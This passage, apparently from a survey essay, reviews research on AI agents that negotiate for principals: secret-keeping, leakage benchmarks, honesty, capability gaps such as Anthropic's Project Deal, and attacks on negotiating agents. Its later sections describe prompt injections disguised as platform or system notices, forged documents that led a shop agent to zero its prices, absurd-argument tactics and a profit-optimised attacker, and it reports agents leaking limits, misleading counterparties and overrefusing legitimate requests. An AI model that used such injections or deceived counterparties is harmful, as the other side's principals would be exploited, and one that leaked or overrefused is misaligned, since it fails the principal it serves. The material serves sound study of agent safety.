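Agents can reach even the 84% only if they walk away from some deals that would help them both. Ausubel and colleagues point out that in 7 cases out of 32, both sides can see from the opened offers that they are giving up such a deal. If agents expected to reopen the talks, they would have a reason to shade their first offers further. In the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, human subjects captured a large part of the gains and behaved roughly as this equilibrium predicts.

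A buyer that discloses all its private information can lose its whole gain from a deal, but if both sides withhold everything, they miss some deals that both wanted. A principal therefore needs an agent that can tell which facts to share.

### Loyalty as control of information

*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's loyalty as control over what the agent discloses and what it believes. The agent must not let the counterparty work out facts that it could use against the principal. The agent must also base its decisions on evidence that its principal has authorised, whatever else the counterparty presents.

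*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) instead starts from American agency law, which governs human agents, and tests five duties. The agent must never accept terms worse than the principal's limit, and it must stay within its authority, keep confidences, make no false factual claims and pursue available remedies. These duties also cover failures unrelated to secrecy, such as signing without permission. The two-way definition is more useful for private information, but it needs testing on awkward cases.

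If the seller asks, "What is your budget?", answering "100" would be honest and helpful but would cost the buyer 20 in the example above, while answering "80" would be a lie. The definition requires neither answer, since the agent can say that it doesn't discuss budgets and ask for the seller's best price. The buyer can authorise the agent to share the budget, perhaps so that the seller can suggest a cheaper design.

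A refusal can give the answer away. If agents with a limit of 80 answer the question and agents with a limit of 100 decline, every refusal reveals a limit of 100. To keep the secret, an agent has to decline whatever its limit is. The wording of a refusal matters too. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, note that "I can't share their medical history" leaks more than "I can't discuss that", and they advise agents to decline without saying what they are withholding. Huang and colleagues' definition covers both problems because it depends on what a counterparty can infer, whereas a search of the transcript for the number 100 would miss the first.

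Deciding what to disclose is hardest when disclosure would enlarge the surplus. Payment on delivery was worth 6 to the machine-part seller and cost the buyer 2, but the two sides can find that trade only if the seller's agent shows some interest in early payment. If the agent explained that the seller is short of cash, it would reveal the seller's impatience, which tends to lower the seller's share. The agent could instead offer the buyer a choice between paying 80 after 90 days and 76 on delivery. The buyer can still infer that early payment is worth about 4 or more to the seller, but it doesn't learn why.

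Huang and colleagues built their test cases so that the agent never needs a secret fact to complete its task. In the payment example, sharing one fact is both useful and risky, so a good score on their test doesn't show that an agent can weigh the benefit against the risk. Their rule about authorised evidence is also strict. The buyer's agent hears about a genuine rival bid from the seller, and it could lose the part if it ignored the bid. A principal would have to authorise its agent to act on such claims after checking them.

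### How often agents leak

Liu's benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, contains 1,764 scenarios about refunds, medical bills, deposits, second-hand sales and similar matters. Liu ran 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the 1,435 scenarios reserved for testing. The counterparty was a script. If an agent revealed its limit, the script offered that limit and refused to improve on it.

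Depending on the model, agents stated their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of the negotiations. They accepted terms worse than the limit in only 1% to 26%, and 16 of the 17 models gave the limit away more often than they broke it. The models mostly treated "never accept less than 145" as a rule about what to accept and didn't keep the number secret. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the best model overall, got $145 from a telecom company after telling it that the client would settle for $165 and would go to the regulator if they couldn't agree on at least $145.

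Liu also measured how much an agent loses by revealing its limit. A simple rule-based agent obtained 70% of the gain that a faithful agent could have reached, but it obtained nothing when Liu added one sentence stating its limit. Adding such a sentence to the first message of two small language models reduced their share of the gain by 30 to 32 percentage points, counting only pairs of runs in which both versions reached a deal and the model had not revealed its limit unprompted. These figures are close to a worst case because the scripted counterparty is harsher than most current ones.

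Of all the agreements, 48% broke the limit, exceeded the agent's authority or disclosed something confidential. False deadlines and invented legal caps made almost no difference, but asking for a secret under a pretext, such as a security check, worked in 2% to 56% of the negotiations where it was tried. Instructions planted in the counterparty's messages worked in 5% to 57%. Liu's published figures don't cover lies to the counterparty.

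Li and Shi's benchmark, PrincipalBench, also penalises agents for saying too little. Its 75 tasks include ultimatums, probes for secrets, and requests to draft documents that might contain a leak. In some tasks the principal makes an ordinary request, and the only way to fail is to refuse it. Without those tasks, an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Of the 13 models that Li and Shi tested, nine failed at most 20% of the time. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B failed 54% to 75% of the time, almost always because they were too cautious. As a group, those three refused legitimate requests in 67% of the tests and leaked private information in 3%. The nine better models leaked it in 12% of the tests, rising to 18% on newly written tasks. The benchmark has no category for lying, and it counts giving in to false urgency as one of several kinds of failure.

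Li and Shi also wrote seven rules for agents, including one to treat the counterparty as a stranger whose claims nobody can verify. In a single run, the rules cut Qwen3-32B's failures from 25% to 12%, but they made the overcautious models worse. They also caused agents to start mistaking their own principal for the counterparty. On 12 tasks designed to provoke this mistake, agents made it nine times. Labelling each message with its sender reduced that to three.

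An agent can reveal private information through its offers as well as its words. In the supply-contract negotiations of Liang and Xu, only the buyer knew whether demand for its product was high (80 units on average) or low (40). A buyer with high demand can gain by posing as one with low demand, because the seller would otherwise charge more. A language model classified what buyers said about their demand in each turn. Buyers with high demand told the truth in 48% of their turns, avoided the subject in 48% and lied in 4%. Buyers with low demand lied in about 1% of theirs.

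Buyers that didn't state their demand could still reveal it through their offers. When a buyer made the first offer, it asked for about 78 units on average if demand was high and 42 if it was low, so a seller could infer its demand from the quantity. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a buyer that moves first also reveals its demand this way in the equilibrium Liang and Xu used as their benchmark. The agents more clearly erred in when they chose to pose as low-demand buyers. In theory, buyers with high demand have the most reason to do this when they are impatient, but the agents did it least then.

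Liang and Xu did not measure how much sellers believed buyers' claims, but the three weakest models accepted loss-making contracts in 19% of their negotiations. In most of these contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn, which suggests bad arithmetic or ignored instructions rather than misplaced trust.

### Misleading the other side for no gain

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured honesty and credulity directly. Agents bargained over cheap goods such as rice and soap under Chatterjee and Samuelson's rules, but with up to six rounds and a message alongside each offer. Each of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, played against a copy of itself. The researchers varied which side knew the other's limit. The seller's limit was always below the buyer's, so a deal could always benefit both sides and the Myerson-Satterthwaite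 theorem did not apply.

A language model then rated the honesty of the agents that knew both limits. A score of 0 means an outright lie, 1 means misleading but technically true, 2 means withholding information without lying, and 4 means full openness even when it hurts the agent. Their average scores were between 1.0 and 1.3, though a second judge found outright lies more often. The uninformed agents scored 2.3 to 2.7 for credulity, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. In one negotiation where each side knew only its own limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller said its minimum price was about $1 higher than it was.

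The uninformed side took between 58% and 70% of the surplus, although in theory the informed side should take most of it. Agents that didn't know the other side's limit opened with a demand beyond it in about two-thirds of negotiations, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew both limits. Informed agents made milder opening demands and conceded more, so not knowing the limit helped the uninformed side much as committing to a tough position would have.

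Leaks can still harm a principal, even though these agents failed to use the information they had. Each of them faced a copy of itself. A counterparty that exploits a leaked limit, as Liu's script does, can take the whole gain.

### What training changes

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and rewarded it only for its own profit. When a trained buyer knew an untrained seller's limit, it lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus. A trained seller that knew an untrained buyer's limit raised the price by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training method. With one method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average.

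Honesty fell by 0.35 points for the trained buyer and by up to 0.72 for the trained seller, although deception was not part of the reward. When the researchers trained both sides together, the agents closed fewer deals, and the total gain fell by up to 14% of the surplus. Buyers from several training runs also became slightly more credulous when neither side knew the other's limit.

Huang and colleagues instead gave the agent a reward equal to its progress on the task minus half its leakage. To measure leakage, a second model that had seen only the conversation tried to reconstruct the principal's secrets after each reply. Leakage was the share of the secrets that this model could recover, weighted by how damaging they were. In other exercises, the agent read a mixture of sound and manipulated evidence and then chose between options. It earned a reward for choosing the option that the sound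 evidence supported and for giving reasons based on that evidence.

| Model | Leakage | Progress on the task | Correct decisions despite manipulated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before and after training | 57.7% → 19.0% | 52.5% → 59.5% | 53.7% → 65.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before and after training | 37.0% → 5.6% | 58.1% → 62.8% | 58.6% → 71.3% |
| Marin-8B, before and after training | 56.6% → 13.0% | 51.5% → 62.5% | 51.6% → 80.5% |
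| GPT-5.5, without this training | 19.3% | 65.0% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, without this training | 11.3% | 65.8% | 87.9% |

The trained models leaked much less without becoming less useful. Most of their remaining leaks were supporting facts that nobody had asked for. Huang and colleagues checked 500 replies from each model and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1% of them. The rates were similar before and after training, so the models had not learned to replace leaks with lies. However, the test scores single replies, and a patient counterparty could piece a secret together from several.

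Li and Shi had less success with a different method, in which a small model learned to imitate a larger one that was following their seven rules. Failures fell from 47.8 to 39.2 per 108 tests by one judge's scoring, but barely changed by another's. Li and Shi concluded that leaking and refusing too much trade off against each other, and that neither prompts nor training had avoided this. Huang and colleagues' results with a trained Qwen3-4B suggest that the trade-off may not be a fixed limit. On PrincipalBench, the model's refusals of legitimate requests fell from 41.7% to 11.1%, while its leaks fell slightly, from 12.0% to 10.2%.

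### Withholding without lying

Developers train assistants to be honest and helpful to whoever is talking to them, which for a negotiating agent is usually the counterparty. Li and Shi quote Anthropic on the effects of training for the opposite. Claude Opus 4.7's training included exercises in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and Anthropic found that these exercises had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Removing them made the next version, Opus 4.8, more honest, but also easier to scam and "less able to negotiate good deals".

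The obvious compromise is an agent that keeps secrets but never lies. A counterparty has no general right to know a buyer's limit, and experienced negotiators don't expect to hear it, so withholding it deceives nobody. Human agents already work under both duties in Liu's list, keeping their principals' confidences and making no false claims for them. The principal can also gain from the agent's honesty, because sellers who know that an agent never lies have a reason to believe it when it reports a rival bid or says that 80 is the buyer's limit.

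Being believed also creates a difficulty. Once sellers trust the agent when it says "80 is our limit", they will take its silence to mean that its limit is 100. The agent can avoid this by never discussing its limit, but then it loses the deals that a believable "80" would have saved. Honesty makes an agent's statements more valuable, but it doesn't eliminate the problem Myerson and Satterthwaite identified, that some worthwhile deals fail because each side's limit is private.

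It is also hard to draw the line between withholding and misleading. A buyer who says "We were hoping for something nearer 70" may be telling the truth and still give the seller a false idea of the buyer's limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' judge classed most informed agents as misleading. Huang and colleagues accept that ethics and law have not settled where ambiguity becomes deception, and they assume truthfulness in their training.

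Principals must disclose some facts. A seller may have to disclose a defect, for example, and a visa applicant an earlier refusal. Huang and colleagues left such cases out of their benchmark, so their results don't show whether a model trained to keep secrets would also hide facts that it must reveal. That risk seems to me the most serious objection to training for confidentiality alone. A test set of facts that agents must disclose would address it directly.

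An honest agent may also do worse against one that misleads, though the evidence is mixed. Among the untrained models, misleading messages did not win the informed side a better price. But when Miceli-Barone and colleagues blocked the messages of a buyer trained for profit, it lost nearly all of its price advantage, which suggests that the advantage came from what it said.

A principal can avoid part of the conflict by not telling the agent its limit. A separate program can store the limit of 100 and block any higher price, and the agent can then truthfully say that it doesn't know how high its principal would go. Liu tested a program that checked one model's binding actions. The program stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements but did not prevent leaks, because it did not read the messages and the model still had the limit in its instructions.

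An agent that cannot see its principal's limit still needs a target price, such as 80, and a way to ask the principal for permission to pay more. If its only rule is to accept any price the program allows, a seller can offer 110, then 105, then 100, and the agent will accept 100, the worst price its principal would tolerate.

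## When one side has the more capable agent

A principal's *bargaining position* consists of its costs and values, its alternatives, the facts it knows and how long it can wait. *Bargaining ability* is how well the agent uses that position. Two agents that start from the same position but get different prices differ in ability. For example, an agent that accepts the first price its program allows overpays because it bargains badly, even though it has leaked nothing and its principal's alternatives are as good as ever.

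Nash assumed equally skilled bargainers, so his solution doesn't account for differences in ability. Economists often represent these differences by giving each side a weight. If the seller's weight is α and the buyer's is 1 − α, the price p that maximises (p − 60)ᵅ(100 − p)¹⁻ᵅ is 60 + 40α. Equal weights give 80 again, and a weight of 0.6 for the seller gives 84. But a price of 84 does not prove that the seller has the better agent, because a more patient seller also gets more than half the surplus in Rubinstein's model. To measure ability, an experimenter has to keep the bargaining position fixed and change only the agent.

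### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind with real belongings. For a week in December 2025, agents running on the company's Claude models traded on behalf of 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled in a company messaging channel without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals were carried out, they closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

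Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Nobody told the participants that the models differed. The table compares the two models. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

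| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Participant's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

These sums are small, but the median price was only $12 and the mean about $20. Together, the two price effects imply that an item cost about $5 more, or a quarter of the mean price, when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

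Haggling skill doesn't explain all of this. Only items that sold have a price, and Anthropic notes that Opus agents may have been better at finding promising trades. The raw averages are even less reliable. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 estimated for the same item, so much of it probably comes from differences in what they sold.

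Participants barely noticed the difference. They rated deals made by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Anthropic also showed them what they would have bought and sold in all four markets and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result.

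The ranking is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference. With 28 people, at least 20 would have to agree for the result to be significant by the usual test. Even if people in general preferred the Opus result two to one, a sample this small would fail that test more often than not. The fairness ratings are steadier, but they don't show whether people can tell the difference, since $38 and $65 may both seem fair for a broken bike.

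Some participants had told Claude to bargain hard, and others had asked it to be nice to their colleagues. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. After the researchers adjusted for asking price, the difference was about $1 and not significant. This comparison is less reliable than the one between models, because participants chose their own bargaining style but were assigned models at random.

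All the participants were volunteers from one company who would see each other at work, and few depended financially on a $12 sale. Strangers bargaining over wages or rent might press an advantage much harder. Nobody was trying to hijack another agent. Every agent also ran on a Claude model, so the experiment can't show how Claude would fare against another developer's agent.

### Project Swap and missing information

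An agent can also bargain well for something its principal doesn't want. In Project Deal, one agent bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) followed up with a more controlled market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for something they would enjoy. Each employee also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared this ranking with the agent's. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but an agent choosing between two books would still pick the wrong one about two times in five.

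The agents traded well on what they knew, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. This loss differs from the one on the bike, which Haiku sold for $38 instead of $65, because there the buyer gained the $27 that the seller lost. Nobody gains when an agent gets its principal a book that the principal won't read and someone else would have loved.

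Similarly, the machine-part seller's agent has no reason to offer a lower price for payment on delivery if it doesn't know that the seller borrows at a high rate. A more capable model wouldn't know this either unless it asked.

The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions. The choice of model again affected the outcomes more than the instructions did, though the instructions may have had some effect. Agents told to be ruthless did slightly better, according to ifeng's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. An advantage that small could easily have gone undetected among Project Deal's 69 participants.

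Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books lower on their lists so that every agent could get one. This suited the event, which was meant to give everyone a summer read. But a principal who had sent an agent to get the best book available would have reason to complain, and a loyalty test that looks only for leaked secrets would not detect the concession.

### Price gaps and expensive mistakes

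Both Anthropic experiments compared models from a single developer. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series. Each model negotiated with every other, as both buyer and seller, over electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 80% of the wholesale cost, where the right choice was to walk away without a deal, to 120% of the retail price.

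OpenAI's o3 got the best prices as both buyer and seller, and GPT-3.5 did worst overall. But o3 closed relatively few deals, and GPT-4.1 made the highest total profit as a seller, about 13 times as much as GPT-3.5. Among Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones got better prices, both against each other and against DeepSeek-R1.

To estimate what a weak agent costs its principal, Zhu and colleagues took 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing they compared, and used the prices DeepSeek-R1 reached when bargaining with itself as the baseline. Three weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than the baseline when buying from R1 and sold for 7% to 14% less when selling to it.

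Measuring losses as a percentage of the price understates the harm to the seller. If the machine-part seller gets 14% less than 80, the price is about 69 and the seller's gain falls by more than half, from 20 to about 9. A buyer who pays 2% more than 80 loses only about 8% of its gain. Weak buyers may have lost little because two R1 agents settled only 6% below retail on average. A buyer that got no discount would have paid only 6% or 7% more than that baseline, while a weak seller could be pushed down to cost. In a market where strong buyers usually get large discounts, a weak buyer would have more to lose.

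Some losses came from an agent's own errors rather than from the other side's better bargaining. The agents' instructions forbade buying over budget and selling below cost, but every model did both at least occasionally.

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
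| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

The weakest bargainers made the most errors, but among the rest, better bargainers did not follow instructions more reliably. o3, the best negotiator on price, went over budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. An error rate of a few percent is high for software that can sign thousands of contracts. Ordinary code that stops the agent from accepting such deals would prevent nearly all of these errors.

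Such code would not have helped the buyers who paid more than the retail price. They did so mostly when their budget was 120% of retail. The seller's agent asked for the budget, and the buyer's agent named it, despite instructions not to reveal it unless necessary. The seller's agent then quoted a price near that figure, and the buyer's agent accepted because it could afford it. Four of the nine models sometimes did this, but the two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not.

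Buyers with generous budgets also settled sooner. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of the difference arises because a buyer with a budget below retail can't accept the retail price. But agents with large budgets also tended to take the first price within budget. If a principal gives an agent a bank balance as its limit, the agent may treat that limit as the amount to spend.

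The most recent of the nine models date from spring 2025. In the newer tests by Liu and by Liang and Xu, the best models rarely accepted terms worse than no deal, but weaker models still did.

### The same model, different principals

Results would differ even if everyone had the same model. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) studied people who delegated a negotiation to an AI agent. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes this kind of research as having people customise an agent, often by writing its prompt, which then negotiates without them. Liang and Xu report that outcomes in Imas and colleagues' experiments still varied substantially between principals. Anthropic says that principals' demographic characteristics and ways of prompting both affected how well their agents did, and acknowledges that this is somewhat in tension with its own result on aggressive instructions.

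The two findings may be compatible. Project Deal tested only how aggressive the instructions were, and both aggressive and mild prompts can be written well or badly. Claude also interviewed all the participants in much the same way, which may have evened out differences that appear when people write prompts alone. The entrants in Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament had no such interview, and their results differed widely.

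Principals also differ in what they ask for. Project Deal's aggressive sellers asked for more and received more, perhaps because their goods were better. But if two people own the same bike and the more confident one tells the agent to ask $90 while the other says $50, equally able agents will probably sell the bikes for different prices. Showing the less confident seller recent prices for similar bikes during the interview would help more than a stronger model would.

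### Would unequal agents widen inequality unnoticed?

Anthropic, Zhu and colleagues, and Vaccaro have all raised the possibility that capable agents will add to existing advantages. The full argument needs four premises:

1. From the same position, a more capable agent gets better terms.
2. Richer people and larger firms will have the more capable agents.
3. Competition between sellers will not cancel the advantage.
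4. People with weaker agents will not notice what they are losing, so they will not switch.

If all four hold, money buys better terms, and better terms bring in more money.

The experiments above support the claim that more capable agents currently get better terms, but it is less certain that they will continue to. Overspending and selling below cost should fade as even cheap models become competent, because an agent can respect a limit without outwitting anyone. Bargaining well, however, depends on how capable an agent is relative to its opponent, so Haiku 4.5 still lost to Opus 4.5 despite being a far better model than GPT-3.5.

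Bargaining theory suggests a limit to how much a more capable agent can gain. If both agents played Rubinstein's equilibrium perfectly, the two sides' patience and alternatives would determine the price, and more ability wouldn't change it. Real agents fall short of this, and specialised training can create a gap even between agents built on the same model, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues found when they trained one purely for profit. A firm that negotiates thousands of contracts has far more reason to pay for such training than a person who sells one car every ten years.

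The main objection to the idea that the rich will have the better agents is that good models are cheap to use. People who can't afford a lawyer or have never learned to negotiate now face professionals by themselves. Vaccaro, quoted by ifeng, says that a capable model could give them professional skill, but that the strongest models could also entrench advantages if the best-resourced are their main users. A fair comparison therefore starts from today's inequality. A tenant whose agent is worse than the landlord's may still pay less rent than they would have agreed to alone. Zhu and colleagues worry about a different case, in which shoppers rely on small models running on their phones while merchants use large ones in data centres. For a house or a salary, though, even a modest improvement in the terms would justify paying for a better model.

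Equal access to better agents can leave both sides worse off. Suppose a better agent costs 1 and moves the price of the machine part by 4 in its principal's favour, unless the other side has one too. If only the seller pays for one, the seller gains 23 after the fee and the buyer gains 16. Each side does better by paying, whatever the other does, but when both pay, the price returns to 80 and each gains 19 instead of 20, because each has paid a fee to the developers. This loss arises only if the better agents are just better at dividing the surplus. Opus users in Project Deal also made more deals, and agents that find more worthwhile trades can leave both sides better off.

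Competition between sellers limits how much a buyer can lose by having a weaker agent. Suppose a second supplier offers the machine part for 62. The first supplier can't charge more than that, so the range left to negotiate shrinks from 40 to 2. A stronger agent that wins an extra tenth of the range then gains 0.2 instead of 4. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to search as well as negotiate, and in the chapter version of their work they argue that agents could dramatically reduce transaction costs. Easier search would bring more rival offers to more buyers. They also expect firms to compete to supply the agents, which should lower the price of good ones.

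But an agent still has to find the second supplier, recognise that its part is equivalent and use the offer, so the agent's ability still matters. Competition also does little when goods are unusual. Project Deal was a market in second-hand belongings, often with only one seller for each item, and Zhu and colleagues gave each buyer a single seller. The price gaps in both studies are therefore a better guide to used cars, rents and salaries than to groceries. Groceries would become more like those markets if shops replaced price labels with haggling agents, because skilled and poor bargainers would no longer pay the same posted price.

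The evidence that people don't notice comes almost entirely from Project Deal, and the small sums make it hard to interpret. Someone who doesn't object to losing $2.45 on a second-hand book might examine a salary much more closely if it came in 10% below a colleague's. But ordinary customers may be even less likely to notice than Project Deal's participants, who saw the results of all four markets side by side. If the seller who got $38 for the bike had seen only that result, they would never have known that another agent could get $65.

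Published comparisons of agents could make up for some of this, as crash tests do for car buyers. Someone selling a single bike can't test two agents on the same sale, so they would have to rely on published results. Large firms will need such comparisons least, because they can run their own. A company with thousands of suppliers can assign two agents to them at random, as Anthropic did with its employees, and see within weeks which one gets better terms.

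## Messages that manipulate the other side's agent

A negotiating agent has to read the other side's messages to receive offers. Those messages can also carry evidence, such as another supplier's quote, and text that looks like an instruction. A buyer of a machine part can therefore gain an advantage by writing a message that the seller's agent mishandles, even if the buyer's own agent is no better than the seller's.

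Most software keeps instructions separate from data. A customer can type anything into the price box of an order form, and the form either treats it as a number or rejects it. A language model processes everything as one sequence of text, and only its training leads it to obey some parts and consider others. Labels that show who wrote each message help, but the model has to interpret the labels too.

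For simpler tasks, developers can avoid the problem by fixing the steps in advance. If a user wants a summary of a web page, ordinary code can rule out payments before the model reads the page, so nothing on the page can trigger one. As Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues explain in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), agents that deal with other agents can't work this way, because each step depends on what the other side has just written.

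### Disguised instructions, persuasion and absurdity

A counterparty can use prompt injection, which disguises an instruction as ordinary content, for example by formatting part of a message as a notice from the platform that hosts the talks. It can also use persuasion that works on people, such as an extreme opening price, a false deadline or an invented credential. Or it can make an absurd argument that a person would quickly dismiss but a model may take seriously.

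Journalists at The Wall Street Journal manipulated Claudius, an AI agent that ran a shop in their newsroom as part of an Anthropic experiment. Nearly 70 of them could message it, and according to PYMNTS, they twice got it to cut every price to zero. They first persuaded it to embrace its "communist roots", and later showed it forged notes of a board meeting that suspended the authority of the AI system supervising it. The shop ended more than $1,000 in the red. A new human employee might also have believed the forged notes, but would not have been swayed by the political argument. Because the journalists were trying to break the shop, the episode is weak evidence of how often an agent would lose money to ordinary customers.

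### An injection that won on price

The MIT tournament shows what prompt injection can do when both sides are agents. The 253 entrants practised on sales of a used lamp and a used table. In the final round, their agents negotiated with each other in three exercises: a chair sale, a lease and a job offer. Vaccaro and colleagues scored each agent across about 120,000 negotiations on how much value it claimed for itself, how much value the two sides created together, how the other side rated the experience, and how few turns it needed.

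Each entrant's instructions were scored for warmth and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests. Warm agents got better ratings from the other side. Dominant agents earned more points in the deals that closed, but those deals created less total value. Dominance had no significant effect on how often agents reached a deal.

The agent that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", combined a prompt injection with a technique from the negotiation author Chris Voss. The injection got the other agent to reveal the offers it was prepared to make. Whenever that agent then offered less, Inject+Voss asked a question that left it to the other agent to improve the offer. Inject+Voss's creator worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

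Counterparts' ratings of Inject+Voss ranked it in the bottom 4%, which badly lowered its overall score. The best all-round agent prepared at length before each negotiation, setting out its goals, its walk-away price and the other side's likely priorities. Its instructions included safeguards to keep counterparts from reading this plan. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, the 93rd for value claimed and the 97th for counterparts' ratings.

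The finding that exploitation isn't worthwhile depends on how the agents were scored. A buyer who will never meet the seller again loses nothing from a bad rating, and Inject+Voss was the best agent to send if only money counts. Its success is weaker evidence about current models, because every agent in the tournament ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model.

### Which models resisted

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers built a simulated market in which customers' agents look for restaurants or building contractors and deal with the businesses' agents. One business put manipulative text in its public description. The text contained false claims of awards, made-up reviews and sales figures, alarming statements about competitors, or one of two prompt injections. The basic injection was disguised as a system instruction to choose that business, and the stronger one as an emergency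 alert about its rivals. The researchers counted how many of three possible payments the business received.

| Customer's model | False awards, made-up reviews and scares | Injections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Stronger version won 1.6 of 3 payments in the restaurant market |
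| GPT-4o | Some extra payments | Often won every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Awards and reviews worked well | Often won every payment |
| Qwen3-4B | Awards and reviews worked well | Often won every payment |

Even the stronger models favoured whichever proposal arrived first, and a business could exploit this without writing anything false. When three identical businesses sent proposals, every model chose the first between 60% and 100% of the time and seldom chose the third. Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted every manipulative description, took the first proposal every time in some conditions. A business facing such customers gains more by replying a second sooner than by cutting its price.

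### Absurd arguments

The manipulative descriptions in that market used familiar tactics. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues suspected that models resist familiar tactics because their training data is full of them, and that nobody had trained or tested models on arguments too silly to fool a person. When they simply asked a language model to invent negotiating tactics, it produced conventional ones, such as anchoring and appeals to authority.

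To get stranger ideas, researchers gave the model about 2,500 Wikipedia articles, one at a time, and asked for tactics based on each. This produced about 30,000 strategies. In one, based on an article about the mathematics of neural networks, the buyer claimed that its payment software could not compute a higher price. Others involved citing an imaginary treaty on coffee prices or treating the goods as hostages.

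A buyer's agent running on GPT-5 then tried these strategies in a negotiation over coffee beans. The seller valued each of its ten beans at $4, and the buyer had $30 and valued each bean at $8. They had five turns. A sale below $4 a bean counted as a loss for the seller, since it was worse than no deal. As sellers, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost in 0.2% of negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5% and Qwen3-4B in 17.1%.

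When GPT-5 played itself without these strategies, it made no losing deals in 1,000 rounds. If its true loss rate had been 0.5%, the chance of that would have been less than 1%, so the strategies almost certainly made a difference. The models resisted conventional pressure and often named the tactic in their reasoning, but Huang, Payne and colleagues give no loss rate for it, so it is unclear how much higher the loss rate was with these strategies. The count of losing deals also leaves out a seller that settled for $4.10 when it would have got $6.

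An average success rate of 0.5% can understate the risk because it mixes good strategies with bad ones. Suppose that 5 messages in 1,000 always work and the rest never do. A buyer that picks at random succeeds 0.5% of the time, but a buyer that has already tried all 1,000 on its own copy of the seller's model can send one of the five and succeed every time.

### An opponent that learns from its profits

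Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, built an attacker that searches this way. In their main game, two agents divide 100, and each has a cost of 30, so a deal creates a surplus of 40, as in the machine-part example. Either side can refuse and get 0.

The attacker is GPT-5.2 with a prompt that a program keeps improving:

1. The program writes several variations of each prompt in its pool.
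2. Each variation plays a number of games against the target agent, which does not change.
3. The program keeps the variations with the highest average profit and starts again.

The program receives only the profit as feedback, with no definition of what counts as an attack. The table gives average gains for six target models, with the attacker tested over 20 games before and after the search.

| Target model | Attacker's gain before search | Attacker's gain after search | Target's gain after search | Target's gain with added rules |
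|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
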